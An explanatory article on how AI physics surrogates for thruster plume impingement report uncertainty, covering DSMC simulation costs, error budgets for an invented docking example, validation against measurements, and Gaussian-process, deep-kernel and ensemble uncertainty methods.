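# Uncertainty estimates from AI physics surrogates and their use in spacecraft mission decisions

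## AI surrogates for spacecraft physics and the decisions that use them

An AI physics surrogate is a neural network, or a similar statistical model, that predicts in seconds what a physics simulation may take hours or days to compute. Engineers use surrogates for the flow of air around aircraft and cars, for the plasma inside chip-making equipment and, more recently, for the forces that one spacecraft's exhaust exerts on another. Some surrogates also estimate how far off each prediction may be. Companies now offer that estimate as a basis for decisions in flight, such as whether a spacecraft may fire a thruster close to another one. A firing that looks safe may do damage if the estimate is too small, while an estimate that is too large leads operators to give up manoeuvres that would have been harmless.

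### Solvers and surrogates

*One Giant Leap for AI Physics*, a post by the chip maker NVIDIA about its simulation models, defines a surrogate as an AI model that has learned from conventional simulation data and can predict new cases in seconds. The simulation program whose results the surrogate learns to reproduce is called a solver. It starts from a shape and a set of conditions, such as a nozzle, a gas temperature and the position of a nearby surface, and calculates the flow from physical laws, usually by dividing space into small cells and advancing in small time steps.

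To train one, engineers choose N sets of inputs, x₁ to x_N, run the solver on each, and store the results, y₁ to y_N. For a thruster problem the inputs might be the distance and angle between two spacecraft and the state of the gas at the nozzle, and the result might be a force. The engineers then adjust the network's internal parameters, θ, to make the average squared error as small as they can:

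L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's prediction for the i-th case. Engineers keep some solver runs out of the training and use them afterwards to test the network. In an NVIDIA developer guide that uses a nuclear reactor as its example, the engineers then put the trained surrogate behind a software interface, where design or uncertainty studies can call it.

The trained network is fast because it computes predictions from its stored parameters instead of simulating the gas, but this also introduces error. For an input that no solver run covered, the prediction is an inference from the runs the engineers did make. The surrogate error is the difference between that prediction and the result the solver would have given.

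An ordinary surrogate gives a single number for each quantity, while a surrogate with uncertainty gives a spread of plausible values, most often as a mean and a standard deviation. The mean, μ, is the centre of the spread and serves as the prediction. The standard deviation, σ, measures the width of the spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. An interval is a pair of values with a stated chance that the true value lies between them. If the spread has the bell shape of the normal distribution, the true value has a 68 percent chance of lying between μ − σ and μ + σ, and a 95 percent chance of lying between μ − 1.96σ and μ + 1.96σ. Some surrogates give the interval directly, without a standard deviation. The standard deviation or interval is the surrogate's reported uncertainty. The percentages hold only if the width and shape of the spread are both right,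 which calculating the interval does not ensure.

### Thruster plumes and the cost of simulating them

Plume impingement happens when thruster exhaust strikes a spacecraft, either the one that fired or one nearby. It matters most in docking, refuelling and repair, when a visiting spacecraft must brake and steer within metres of another. Stewart and Lumpkin (2017), in *DSMC simulations of the Shuttle Plume Impingement Flight EXperiment (SPIFEX)*, list loads, heating and contamination as the effects on the firing spacecraft and its neighbours.

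The load pushes the client away and, if it acts off-centre, turns it. Solar arrays make the turning worse because they are large, light and far from the centre of mass. A force of a quarter of a newton is roughly the weight of 25 grams on Earth, but acting four metres out it gives a torque of 1 newton-metre. On a satellite with an illustrative moment of inertia of 1,000 kg·m², ten seconds of that torque produces a rotation of about 0.6 degrees per second, which the client's attitude control has to stop in the middle of a docking. The same push bends the array and strains its hinges. The exhaust can also heat the surfaces it reaches and leave deposits on solar cells, which then produce less power. The plume also carries fast droplets of unburnt propellant that erode the surfaces they strike (Cabrera, 2023, *Modeling Fuel Droplets in RCS Engine Exhaust Plume*).

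Predicting the force and heating from a plume in orbit is slow because the gas thins out until its molecules travel a long way between collisions, so a solver can't treat it as a continuous fluid, as it can with air near the ground. Engineers instead use direct simulation Monte Carlo (DSMC), which follows a sample of typically millions to hundreds of millions of simulated molecules, each representing a very large number of real ones. In each time step, the program moves the molecules, records the momentum and energy of those that hit a surface, and picks random pairs within each cell to collide. It calculates the force from the recorded momentum and the heating from the recorded energy.

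The cells must be smaller than the mean free path, which is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. That distance is short in the dense gas near the nozzle, so the program needs a great many cells. Terracciano (2025), in a NASA presentation to the Thermal and Fluids Analysis Workshop, reports that simulating a single thruster plume in a volume of about 35 cubic metres took more than 48 hours on a 64-thread processor. Before the run can start, someone has to build a geometry without gaps and a mesh for it, and a mesh or time step that is too coarse can badly underestimate the results. Some of Terracciano's runs reached the machine's 512-gigabyte memory limit and had to use a coarser mesh. Computers have improved a great deal since 1994, when a Space Shuttle experiment measured plume forces in orbit. The Shuttle's thrusters were then too large to simulate with DSMC, but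 Stewart and Lumpkin were able to do so in 2017.

Each run simulates one arrangement of the two spacecraft, but the arrangement changes continuously during a docking. Relative position and orientation together take six numbers to describe. Ten values of each would require a million runs, which at 48 hours each would take that processor about 5,500 years. Terracciano counts twelve numbers, six for each spacecraft, and calls it unrealistic to cover them with DSMC.

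### What planners do without a full simulation

Mission planners therefore work with simpler rules. The simplest is not to fire a thruster when the other spacecraft is inside a cone that starts at the nozzle. A slightly more detailed version assigns the cone a gas density, treats the other spacecraft as a set of flat plates, and computes a force from the overlap. Terracciano derived a rule of the simplest kind for a 16,000-kilogram vehicle with sixteen thrusters. According to this rule, the forward thrusters have a negligible effect on the target as long as it stays within an elliptic cone measuring 78 degrees along its major axis and 12 degrees along its minor axis. He treats the rule as a soft constraint, a preference that the guidance software may trade against other aims.

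Other planners treat the rule as a hard constraint. In *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*, Starek, Schmerling and colleagues (2016) built a planner that assembles a route to the target from many short segments and discards any segment that breaks a constraint. In their simulated approach in low Earth orbit, the hard constraints include plume impingement and keep-out zones, which are regions around the target that the visitor may not enter. The planner has to test many candidate segments, and Starek and colleagues point out that computing power on board is limited, so each test has to require little computation. Modeling the plume as a cone meets that requirement, but a cone wide enough to be safe also forbids harmless firings, and the resulting detours use extra propellant and time.

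Fast approximate formulas fall between the cone and the full simulation, and Terracciano contributes one of them. He takes the view factor from the theory of radiant heat, where it measures the share of radiation leaving one surface that reaches another. His program divides both spacecraft into small triangles, multiplies the view factor for each pair by the plume pressure at that point and by a correction fitted to DSMC runs, and adds up the forces. When checked against an exact formula for two facing discs, the view factors were off by 30 percent at a separation of 0.1 metres, 9 percent at one metre, and about 1 percent or less from five metres outwards.

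The method still gives useful rough magnitudes. With 400-newton thrusters, plume forces on the target were negligible at 15 metres. For an aborted docking, in which the vehicles separate after failing to latch, Terracciano found forces from a few thousandths of a newton to 0.5 newtons, and torques from about 0.01 newton-metres to the order of a newton-metre. At those levels, he thought local heating was unlikely to be a problem and expected little contamination even from repeated dockings, but he flagged the position of the solar arrays as a possible concern when the vehicle has rolled far from its nominal angle. In a case like his, the forces and torques on the target deserve more attention than the heating.

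### The 2026 announcements

An AI surrogate could in principle come close to the detail of DSMC and the speed of a cone model. In a press release of 21 April, the simulation software company Flexcompute (2026) said it had built such a surrogate for plume impingement with the aerospace contractor Northrop Grumman, using PhysicsNeMo, NVIDIA's open-source framework for models of this kind. According to the release, the model makes accurate predictions in seconds and has "built-in uncertainty estimation". Flexcompute says conventional approaches often need millions of simulations, and that its model could make mission preparation up to 100 times faster. It also expects more confident control, better use of fuel and lighter structural margins. Whether a reported uncertainty justifies a smaller margin, which is the distance engineers keep between a predicted value and its limit, is a separate question.

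These are the companies' claims, and they describe the gain differently. Flexcompute claims seconds instead of months and applies the factor of 100 to mission preparation. Northrop Grumman, in an account carried by ASDNews, claims seconds instead of days and applies the factor to "a key aspect of product development". The factor of 100 cannot be the speed-up of a single prediction, because going from 48 hours to ten seconds would be a factor of about 17,000. It more plausibly describes a whole process, including the training simulations and the human work, but neither company sets out the calculation.

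The gaps on uncertainty are more serious. Neither account explains how the model computes its uncertainty, how many solver runs it was trained on, or which spacecraft shapes and distances those runs covered. Neither gives a test result, such as how often the solver's answer fell inside the stated interval. Northrop Grumman's account does not mention uncertainty at all. An outside engineer therefore cannot judge from these accounts whether the model's standard deviations are the right size. The best public tests of surrogates' uncertainty estimates are for cars and aerofoils, and it is an open question how far their results apply to a plume in a vacuum.

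Flexcompute (2026) has since developed the product further, and on 4 November it launched what it calls a Physics Twin for Space Plume Impingement, for docking and refuelling missions. NewsBreak's *Flexcompute Introduces Physics Twin for Space Plume Impingement to Assess Thruster Effects* relays the company's announcement, which offers the tool to both engineers and AI agents and promises to cover a wider range of manoeuvres with less computing than DSMC. This is again the company's own description.

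### Design, approval and control

How much harm a wrong prediction can do depends on what happens between the prediction and the firing. In a design study, a good deal happens. Northrop Grumman has also built a surrogate for thruster nozzles, with the simulation company Luminary Cloud, and NVIDIA describes how the team generated a large set of solver results to train it, so that designers could explore thousands of options. DefenseScoop reports that a conventional simulation can take up to 12 hours, against seconds for the new model. If the surrogate ranks a poor nozzle too highly, the designers can find out when they run the solver on their shortlist, well before anyone builds the thing. The error costs them some time. (It can also hide a good design that never reaches the shortlist, and nobody will notice that.)

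Approving manoeuvres before a flight leaves less time for solver runs. The mission team has a planned approach and a range of departures from it, and must decide which firings to allow. In the days or weeks available, it can run the solver on some cases but nowhere near all of them. A sensible team would use the surrogate to screen every case, then run the solver on those closest to the limit and those with the largest reported uncertainty. Because the reported uncertainty helps determine which cases are checked, the team may never check a case with a wrong prediction and a small standard deviation.

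Real-time control leaves no time to run a solver. A spacecraft that has drifted off its planned path must choose a thruster within seconds, and no computer can finish a DSMC run that quickly. Research on learned models for docking is moving toward real-time control. Tomaswick (2026), in *Stanford Engineers Teach Spacecraft to "Dream" Their Way to the Space Station*, reports on a preprint in which an AI runs a series of "mental simulations" to steer a docking, although that work does not model plumes. Flexcompute's April release is also aimed at control, since it refers to predictions "in real time" and to the uncertainty estimates that robust control requires, but it reports no use in flight. During real-time control, the reported uncertainty is the software's only warning of surrogate error, and it comes from the same model that may be wrong.

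### An invented docking example

This example and its numbers are invented. A servicing spacecraft is a few metres from a client satellite and approaching it slightly too fast. It can brake with a thruster whose plume will strike the client's solar array, or it can back away with other thrusters and try again later, which would take extra propellant and time. The client's operator has set a limit of 0.40 N on the total force on the array. The total force is the decision quantity, the number to compare with the limit.

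The surrogate on board predicts a force of 0.25 N, with a reported standard deviation of 0.05 N. These values are invented but realistic in size, since the forces in Terracciano's aborted docking reached 0.5 N. If the distribution is normal, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.15 N to 0.35 N, entirely below the limit of 0.40 N. The limit is three reported standard deviations above the prediction. Whether the spacecraft should fire depends first on which errors the 0.05 N includes.

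## Which errors the reported uncertainty covers

The 0.05 N in the docking example can only describe how far the surrogate is likely to be from the solver. When engineers train a surrogate on solver runs alone, the training error compares its predictions with solver results, not with measured forces. Suppose droplets in the real exhaust add 0.1 N to the force on the array, and the solver leaves them out. Training would produce the same surrogate, with the same standard deviation of 0.05 N, as it would if the droplets added nothing, so the reported uncertainty contains no information about them, however carefully the engineers compute it.

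### From the prediction to the real force

Several different errors separate the prediction from the force that acts on the array. Let x be the inputs the software has, such as distance, angle and thruster settings, and x* their true values. The surrogate predicts s(x) and the solver would give h(x). An exact solution of the solver's equations, which no computer can produce, would be m(x). The average real force over many firings under the true conditions is r(x*), and the force in one particular firing is R. Then

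s(x) − R = [s(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − m(x*)] + [m(x*) − r(x*)] + [r(x*) − R]

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation is exact.

| Difference | Name | Example in a plume | Covered by a surrogate trained only on solver runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s(x) − h(x) | Surrogate error | The network smooths over a sharp pressure peak | Yes, if the estimate is sound |
| h(x) − m(x) | Numerical error | The cells are too large for the dense gas near the nozzle | No |
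| m(x) − m(x*) | Input error | The client is 4.2 metres away and the software has 4.0 | Only if someone varies the inputs |
| m(x*) − r(x*) | Model-form error | The solver leaves out droplets | No |
| r(x*) − R | Variation between firings | A valve opens slightly late | No |

Numerical error enters a surrogate through its training data. Terracciano started his plume runs with cells 4 centimetres across. He split them into quarters throughout the volume and into sixteenths near surfaces, but could only split them into thirds in the runs that reached the memory limit. A surrogate trained on both kinds of run would reproduce the errors of the coarse runs along with the physics, and its standard deviation could be small because it reproduced those errors well.

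The errors named in the table are hard to separate in practice. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, divides the total error into structural, parameter and numerical parts, but stresses that this division is not unique because different causes can produce the same discrepancy. If a predicted force is 10 percent too low, the cause could be a coarse mesh, a wrong gas temperature at the nozzle or the missing droplets, and one force measurement is not enough to tell which. Smyl adds that model error tends to have structure and often doesn't follow a normal distribution. In both of his examples, a deformed steel plate and the voltages around a conducting disc, a normal distribution fits the error histogram badly, so the percentages usually taken from that distribution may not hold.

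### Epistemic, aleatoric and residual variance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more relevant data could reduce it. For example, if nobody has simulated a plume at a certain angle, the uncertainty about the force at that angle is epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, which more data can't remove. If a valve's opening time varies randomly from pulse to pulse, the uncertainty about the next pulse is aleatoric.

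This division works poorly for a surrogate of a deterministic solver, which gives the same answer every time it runs on the same inputs. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, the PhysicsNeMo guide to these methods, uses the example of a common type of airflow simulation that calculates a steady average flow. Each shape leads to exactly one flow field, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty to estimate. Many surrogates still have an output for noise, and training sets it above zero because the prediction errors never vanish completely. That output then measures the errors that remain because the surrogate can't reproduce every feature of the solver's result. A map of this residual variance shows where the surrogate fits badly.

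Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, an NVIDIA study of surrogates for computer-aided engineering, add the two parts to get the total predicted variance:

σ²_pred = σ²_epi + σ²_res

The invented 0.05 N could combine an epistemic standard deviation of 0.03 N with a residual one of 0.04 N, since 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.05². More solver runs near the case should shrink the 0.03 N. They may barely reduce the 0.04 N if the network is too simple to fit a sharp feature in the flow, though a more flexible network might help. More data will therefore not reliably remove residual variance, even though it is not physical randomness.

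Some surrogates leave it out. Two common methods run several networks, or one network several times with random changes, and report how much the predictions disagree. In the versions that Tangsali and colleagues tested, this disagreement estimates the epistemic part alone. Such a figure may be too small even for the surrogate error, before anyone considers the real world. (The formulas behind each method come in the next section.)

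DSMC plume solvers simulate random collisions, so they give slightly different forces from one run to the next, even with the same inputs. NVIDIA lists stochastic solvers like these among the cases in which the fitted noise keeps its usual aleatoric meaning. That is right for the solver's output, but the scatter comes from the simulation, not the thruster. Averaging over four times as many independent samples halves the scatter without changing the variation between real firings. A noise output trained on DSMC results therefore combines the solver's random scatter with the surrogate's remaining misfit, and doesn't measure the variation between firings.

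The word "discrepancy" can cause a similar mistake. NVIDIA calls the residual variance a model-discrepancy variance and takes the idea from work on fitting computer models to measurements. The founding paper is by Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*. In its common form, their method writes a measurement z as

z(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where η is the output of the computer model with adjustable parameters θ, ε is measurement noise, and δ is the model discrepancy. The discrepancy is what separates the model from the real process even with the best-fitting parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated it from physical observations, and one of their examples uses data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. NVIDIA applies similar mathematics to the difference between a surrogate and its solver, where no physical observation is involved. A surrogate with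 a "model-discrepancy" term may thus never have been near a measurement, and a buyer should ask what data the supplier fitted that term to.

### What a plume solver leaves out

The model-form error of a plume solver could have many sources. According to Terracciano, DSMC idealises the formation of droplets and solid particles in the exhaust, the residue that a nozzle expels, the wear of its heat-resistant coating, the damage and debris that fast particles cause when they hit a surface, and electric charge on the spacecraft and in the plume. The solver treats colliding molecules as simple spheres, which obscures how they exchange internal energy. It relies on empirical data for what happens when gas meets a wall, where molecules may stick or react. Terracciano's 48-hour example also assumed that the gas does not react chemically as it expands.

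Other idealisations concern the thruster. Real thrusters differ from one another and change as they age, and the pressure regulators that feed them let the ratio of fuel to oxidiser drift. The flow also takes time to build up and die away. This could matter in docking, because a spacecraft makes small corrections with short pulses, and the flow is building up or dying away for much of each pulse. Some of these effects would make the same command produce different forces from one firing to the next.

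Terracciano doesn't say how large any of these effects is, and finding out would take measurements. He describes data from orbit for checking plume forces as sparse and names only SPIFEX, the 1994 Space Shuttle experiment. One experiment with the Shuttle's thrusters can reveal a serious fault in a solver, but it can't establish the solver's error for a different engine firing at a different satellite.

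### Comparing a solver with measurements

When measurements exist, engineers can use them to validate a simulation, which means comparing it with reality. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a standard, V&V 20, for doing this in fluid dynamics and heat transfer. The procedure starts with the comparison error, E = S − D, where S is the simulation result and D is the measured value. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories call this difference the prediction bias error.

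Both S and D differ from the true value. The simulation contains model-form, numerical and input errors, and the measurement has an error of its own, so

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

Engineers can calculate E, but they don't know the separate errors. They estimate a standard uncertainty, in effect a standard deviation, for each one except the model-form error and combine them, assuming that they are independent, into the validation uncertainty:

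u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

If the errors follow the normal distribution, the model-form error has about a 95 percent chance of lying between E − 2u_val and E + 2u_val. When E is several times larger than u_val, most of the difference must come from the model's form. When E is smaller than u_val, the comparison is consistent with a model-form error of zero but also with one of two or three times u_val, so a noisy experiment can make a bad solver look acceptable.

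The result also applies only where someone has made a measurement. According to ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations* (2006), its standards quantify accuracy for "specified variables at specified validation points". ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) calls the set of tested conditions the validation domain. A test at five metres in a vacuum chamber gives the solver's error under those conditions, and engineers need a further argument to apply that error estimate at two metres in orbit.

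### A propulsion model fitted to measurements

Marks, Eckels and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification of a multi-component Hall thruster model at varying facility pressures*, fitted a model to measured data. Hall thrusters are electric engines that accelerate ionised gas. Their physics differs from that of a chemical braking thruster, but the problem of relating a model to reality is the same. The team combined models of the cathode, the discharge inside the engine and the plume. They started with wide ranges for the unknown parameters and used the measurements to find plausible combinations, drawing 50,000 parameter sets and discarding the first half. They then ran the model with 1,000 of the remaining sets while varying the voltage, gas flow and chamber pressure by a few percent. The resulting intervals cover uncertainty in both the parameters and the inputs, which is more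 than a surrogate trained only on solver runs can cover.

They still missed the thrust of one of the engines, the SPT-100, which had flown on two Russian Express satellites.

| | Measured thrust, ± two standard deviations | Model's median | Model's 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 84.6 ± 2.4 mN | 75.2 mN | 71.2 to 78.7 mN |
| In orbit | 83.3 ± 3.2 mN | 76.6 mN | 73.1 to 80.3 mN |

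In the terms of V&V 20, the comparison error E on the ground is −9.4 mN. The measurement has a standard deviation of 1.2 mN and the model's interval implies one of about 2.3 mN, so u_val is about 2.6 mN if numerical error is negligible, and E is more than three times as large. This may be partly because the model used an estimate of the gas flow, which nobody had measured on these satellites. If thrust rises in proportion to flow, the estimate would have to be about 12 percent too low to explain the whole error, but the team had allowed a standard deviation of only 2 percent. The model also predicted too little thrust in a separate set of 119 ground-test conditions, for which the team reports no missing flow measurements, so the flow estimate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

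The model also predicted that thrust would rise slightly from ground to orbit, but the measured average fell by 1.3 mN. The team counts this as a wrong trend, although the fall is smaller than the measurement uncertainty and may not be real. The vacuum chambers used for ground tests always contain some leftover gas, which changes how a Hall thruster performs. The pressure in these ground tests was about a hundred times that in orbit.

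A second engine, the H9, gives a clearer case of model-form error. Its measured ion current peaks 7 degrees away from the engine's axis, but the formula in the plume model always puts the peak on the axis, so no choice of parameters can reproduce it. On test data from another laboratory, the predicted current density was off by 34 percent, compared with a nominal measurement uncertainty of 20 percent. That error varied by only about 2 percentage points across the plausible parameter sets because they all used the same formula, so the small spread did not indicate how large the error was.

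The group's earlier work did use a surrogate, which matched the measured thrust in the training data to within 2.5 percent. The underlying model, run with the same fitted parameters, missed by 29 percent. The fit had apparently found parameters for which the surrogate's error cancelled the model's. Anyone who had compared only the surrogate with the measurements would have wrongly concluded that both the surrogate and the model were accurate.

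Adjusting a solver's parameters to match test data can hide the solver's faults, even without a surrogate. Suppose a solver that leaves out droplets gives 0.20 N where a test gave 0.25 N. Engineers could raise the assumed gas flow until the numbers agreed, but the solver would then be wrong wherever droplets add less than they did in the test. A discrepancy term doesn't fully prevent this. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites an earlier demonstration that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method still gives biased parameters unless the analyst knows the form of the discrepancy beforehand. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) points out that the method's predictions of the physical result are more robust than its parameter estimates. Among the measured conditions, this is somewhat reassuring for a docking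 team, which needs the force and not the parameters. Further from those conditions, the prediction depends more heavily on the parameters and on the analyst's assumptions about the discrepancy.

### The error budget for the docking example

In the invented docking example, the surrogate reports a standard deviation of 0.05 N. The mission team has compared the solver with ground tests and allows 0.06 N for the difference between solver and reality, including numerical error. The remaining entry covers inputs and variation between firings. Far enough from the nozzle, gas density falls roughly as the inverse square of distance, so a 5 percent error in a distance of four metres changes a force of 0.25 N by about 10 percent, or 0.025 N. If the thruster's output varies by 6 percent, the force changes by 0.015 N. Combined in quadrature, these two errors come to about 0.03 N.

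For independent errors the variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is

√(0.05² + 0.06² + 0.03²) = √0.0070 ≈ 0.084 N

The total standard deviation is two-thirds larger than the one the surrogate reports, which raises the top of the 95 percent interval from 0.35 N to 0.41 N, just above the limit. About half of the total variance comes from differences between the solver's results and reality. Halving the surrogate's standard deviation from 0.05 N to 0.025 N would therefore lower the total standard deviation only to 0.072 N.

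The team must also count each error only once. If it had obtained the 0.06 N by comparing the surrogate, rather than the solver, with the tests, that figure would already include the surrogate error, and adding the 0.05 N would count it twice.

Adding variances is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated. If a coarse mesh makes the solver underestimate pressure peaks and the surrogate smooths the same peaks further, both errors lower the predicted force. For two errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the total variance has an extra term, 2ρσ₁σ₂. With a correlation of 0.5, the total uncertainty in the example rises from 0.084 N to 0.10 N.

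The team should correct for a shared bias, an error with the same sign and similar size in every prediction, before combining the other errors. If leaving out droplets makes the solver 0.06 N too low each time, the team should raise the prediction from 0.25 N to 0.31 N and combine only the other two errors. This gives a standard deviation of 0.058 N and puts the limit about 1.5 standard deviations away. If the team instead included the 0.06 N in the sum of squares, it would be treating the solver as equally likely to be too high or too low, and the limit would appear to be 1.8 standard deviations away. Smyl calls widening the uncertainty an implicit treatment of model error and adding a correction an explicit one. He also describes a method that does both. Analysts run a detailed model and a simplified one on the same inputs, use the average difference as a correction, and add the spread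 of the differences to the uncertainty.

The distinction between independent errors and a shared bias matters more over repeated firings. Over ten firings, independent errors of 0.06 N largely cancel, and the error in the average force has a standard deviation of about 0.019 N. Averaging does not reduce a shared bias of 0.06 N, however many firings are included. If the team knows only that the bias could be up to 0.06 N in either direction, it can keep the bias outside the square root and repeat the calculation for central values from 0.19 N to 0.31 N, each with a standard deviation of 0.058 N.

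## How a learned surrogate computes its uncertainty

The 0.05 N in the docking example was given without a derivation. To obtain such a number, engineers must either add an output to an ordinary surrogate that describes the spread or make repeated predictions and measure their scatter. NVIDIA calls these closed-form and sampling methods. PhysicsNeMo, the framework behind Flexcompute's plume model, offers both. Gaussian processes give the spread in closed form, while dropout and ensembles sample it. The methods measure different things and fail in different ways, so it matters which one a supplier used.

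### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts a new case from its similarity to cases the solver has already run. It assumes that the results at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance of the results at two inputs, which measures how closely they vary together. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, give a popular choice:

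k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ_f is the standard deviation the model would report without any data, and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which results stay similar. Training chooses both numbers, along with a noise variance σ_n², to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigns to the solver results y:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ_n²I| + constant

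K is the table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything.

For a new input x*, let k* be the list of kernel values between x* and the training inputs. If the results have an average of zero, the prediction and its variance are

μ(x*) = k*ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y

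σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k*

The variance is largest when there is no training data, and each training run similar to the new input reduces it. With a single training run, no noise, and σ_f and ℓ both equal to 1, the variance at a distance d from that run is 1 − exp(−d²). The standard deviation is therefore zero at the run itself, 0.47 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.99 at a distance of 2.

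In a hypothetical plume example, σ_f is 0.1 N and the fitted length scale ℓ is one metre. The model's uncertainty is 0.047 N half a metre from the training run and 0.099 N two metres away. Ten metres away it is only 0.1 N, even if the prediction there is wrong by 0.5 N, because the uncertainty cannot exceed σ_f. It also depends heavily on the length scale. If ℓ were two metres instead of one, the uncertainty at half a metre would be 0.025 N.

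The solver results y affect the variance only through the fitted σ_f, ℓ and σ_n, which are the same for every input. At equal distances from the training runs, the model therefore gives the same uncertainty where the force changes smoothly as at the edge of a solar array, where a small shift determines whether the dense core of the plume hits the array.

### Inducing points and learned features

The table K has a row for every training point, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of points. Tangsali and colleagues trained their car surrogate on 3,252 shapes and sampled 51,200 surface points from each, about 166 million in total. The usual remedy is to summarise the data with a much smaller set of artificial inputs, called inducing points, and to adjust their positions and values during training. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward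 Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the reduction in computation as from the order of n³ to m²n, for n training points and m inducing points. With 100,000 training points and 1,000 inducing points, the computation falls by a factor of 10,000.

Tangsali and colleagues used 1,024 inducing points per output for cars and aerofoils, and 512 for car crashes. With inducing points, the variance grows with distance from those points rather than from the training runs. If no inducing point lies near a group of training runs, the estimated uncertainty there is large even though the training data covers that region.

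Distance is also hard to define for a complicated input. Two spacecraft shapes may differ at thousands of mesh points without any effect on the plume force, or differ only at one antenna that changes the force substantially. Deep kernel learning therefore passes the input through a neural network first and measures distance between the network's outputs, called features. The kernel becomes k(g(x), g(x′)), where g is the network. Engineers usually train the network and the Gaussian process together. In the car surrogate, the main network produces 448 features at each surface point, a smaller network compresses them to 16, and a seventeenth number records their overall size.

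Learned features introduce a new failure, called feature collapse, in which g maps an unfamiliar input close to the features of a training run and the Gaussian process gives it too small a standard deviation. In the example with one training run, an input at a true distance of 2 should get a standard deviation of 0.99. If the network maps the input to a distance of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.47, and at a distance of zero it is zero.

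To test this, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained classifiers on small photographs of animals and vehicles and showed them pictures of house numbers. One deep-kernel method classified the familiar photographs with 93.6 percent accuracy, but its uncertainty separated them from the house numbers with a score of only 0.498, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second method scored 0.876. With networks constrained to roughly preserve distances between inputs in their features, the two methods scored 0.959 and 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

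Researchers disagree about whether the training objective itself causes the collapse. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that once σ_f takes its best value, the fit term in the marginal likelihood is constant. Training can then improve the objective mainly through the second term, which it does by making the training points look more alike. Van Amersfoort and colleagues adopt this explanation. Wilson and colleagues, who include the inventors of deep kernel learning, reply that the best value of σ_f depends on the features as well:

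σ̂_f² = (1/N) yᵀ(K̂ + σ̂_n²I)⁻¹y

K̂ and σ̂_n² are the kernel table and the noise variance, each divided by σ_f². Substituting this expression puts a fit term back into the objective, which therefore still penalises features that fit the results badly. They add that if the original argument held, ordinary Gaussian processes would also choose huge length scales and fit nearly straight lines, which does not happen.

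The reply weakens the explanation but does not change the measured score of 0.498. The restored fit term also constrains only how the network treats the training data. It penalises the network for merging two training runs with different forces, but the objective contains no result for an unfamiliar case, so the term can't stop the network from placing that case on top of a familiar one. Both sides accept that the method can go wrong in training. Ober and colleagues found that it can overfit worse than an ordinary network, and Wilson and colleagues say its performance is sensitive to the details of training.

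NVIDIA rates this method as the hardest of its three to get right, and the PhysicsNeMo version is still experimental. Some of the pitfalls are easy to miss:

- Engineers often divide each feature vector by its length to keep the kernel's inputs in a fixed range. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce vectors of unusual length, so this step throws away one of the best signs of unfamiliarity. The seventeenth number in the car surrogate preserves it.
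- Training can raise the likelihood by widening the variance instead of improving the prediction. Adding an ordinary squared-error term to the objective prevents this.
- The software needs the total number of training points. An engineer who enters the number of shapes instead, with 12,288 points per shape as in NVIDIA's example, changes the weight of one term in the objective by a factor of 12,288.

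The Gaussian process may also contribute little to the reported uncertainty. Tangsali and colleagues add a small network that predicts the residual variance, which is fitted to the errors that remain after training. For cars, the Gaussian process's standard deviation averaged about a tenth of the total standard deviation, or roughly 1 percent of the variance. Nearly all the rest came from the added network, which doesn't measure distance from the training data.

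### Deep ensembles

An ensemble is a group of surrogates that engineers train separately for the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks as a default. Each network starts from different random parameters and trains on the same solver runs in a different random order. All five must fit those runs, so they tend to agree near them, but they can differ between and beyond them.

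Suppose five networks predict forces of 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32 N on the solar array. Their mean is 0.25 N, and their standard deviation is

s = √[Σ(fᵢ − 0.25)² / (5 − 1)] = √(0.0104 / 4) ≈ 0.051 N

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of networks instead of by one less than that number. Their method would give 0.046 N. Software libraries also differ on this, and with five networks the choice changes the answer by about a tenth.

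The networks share their training data, architecture and inputs, so they can share an error. The error of network i is b + dᵢ, where b is common to all five networks and dᵢ is specific to network i. The spread depends only on the dᵢ. If the solver's force is 0.36 N and all five networks smooth over the same sharp pressure peak, their average of 0.25 N is 0.11 N too low, which is more than twice the reported standard deviation of 0.05 N. Training fifty networks would estimate the standard deviation more precisely but would not reduce the 0.11 N error.

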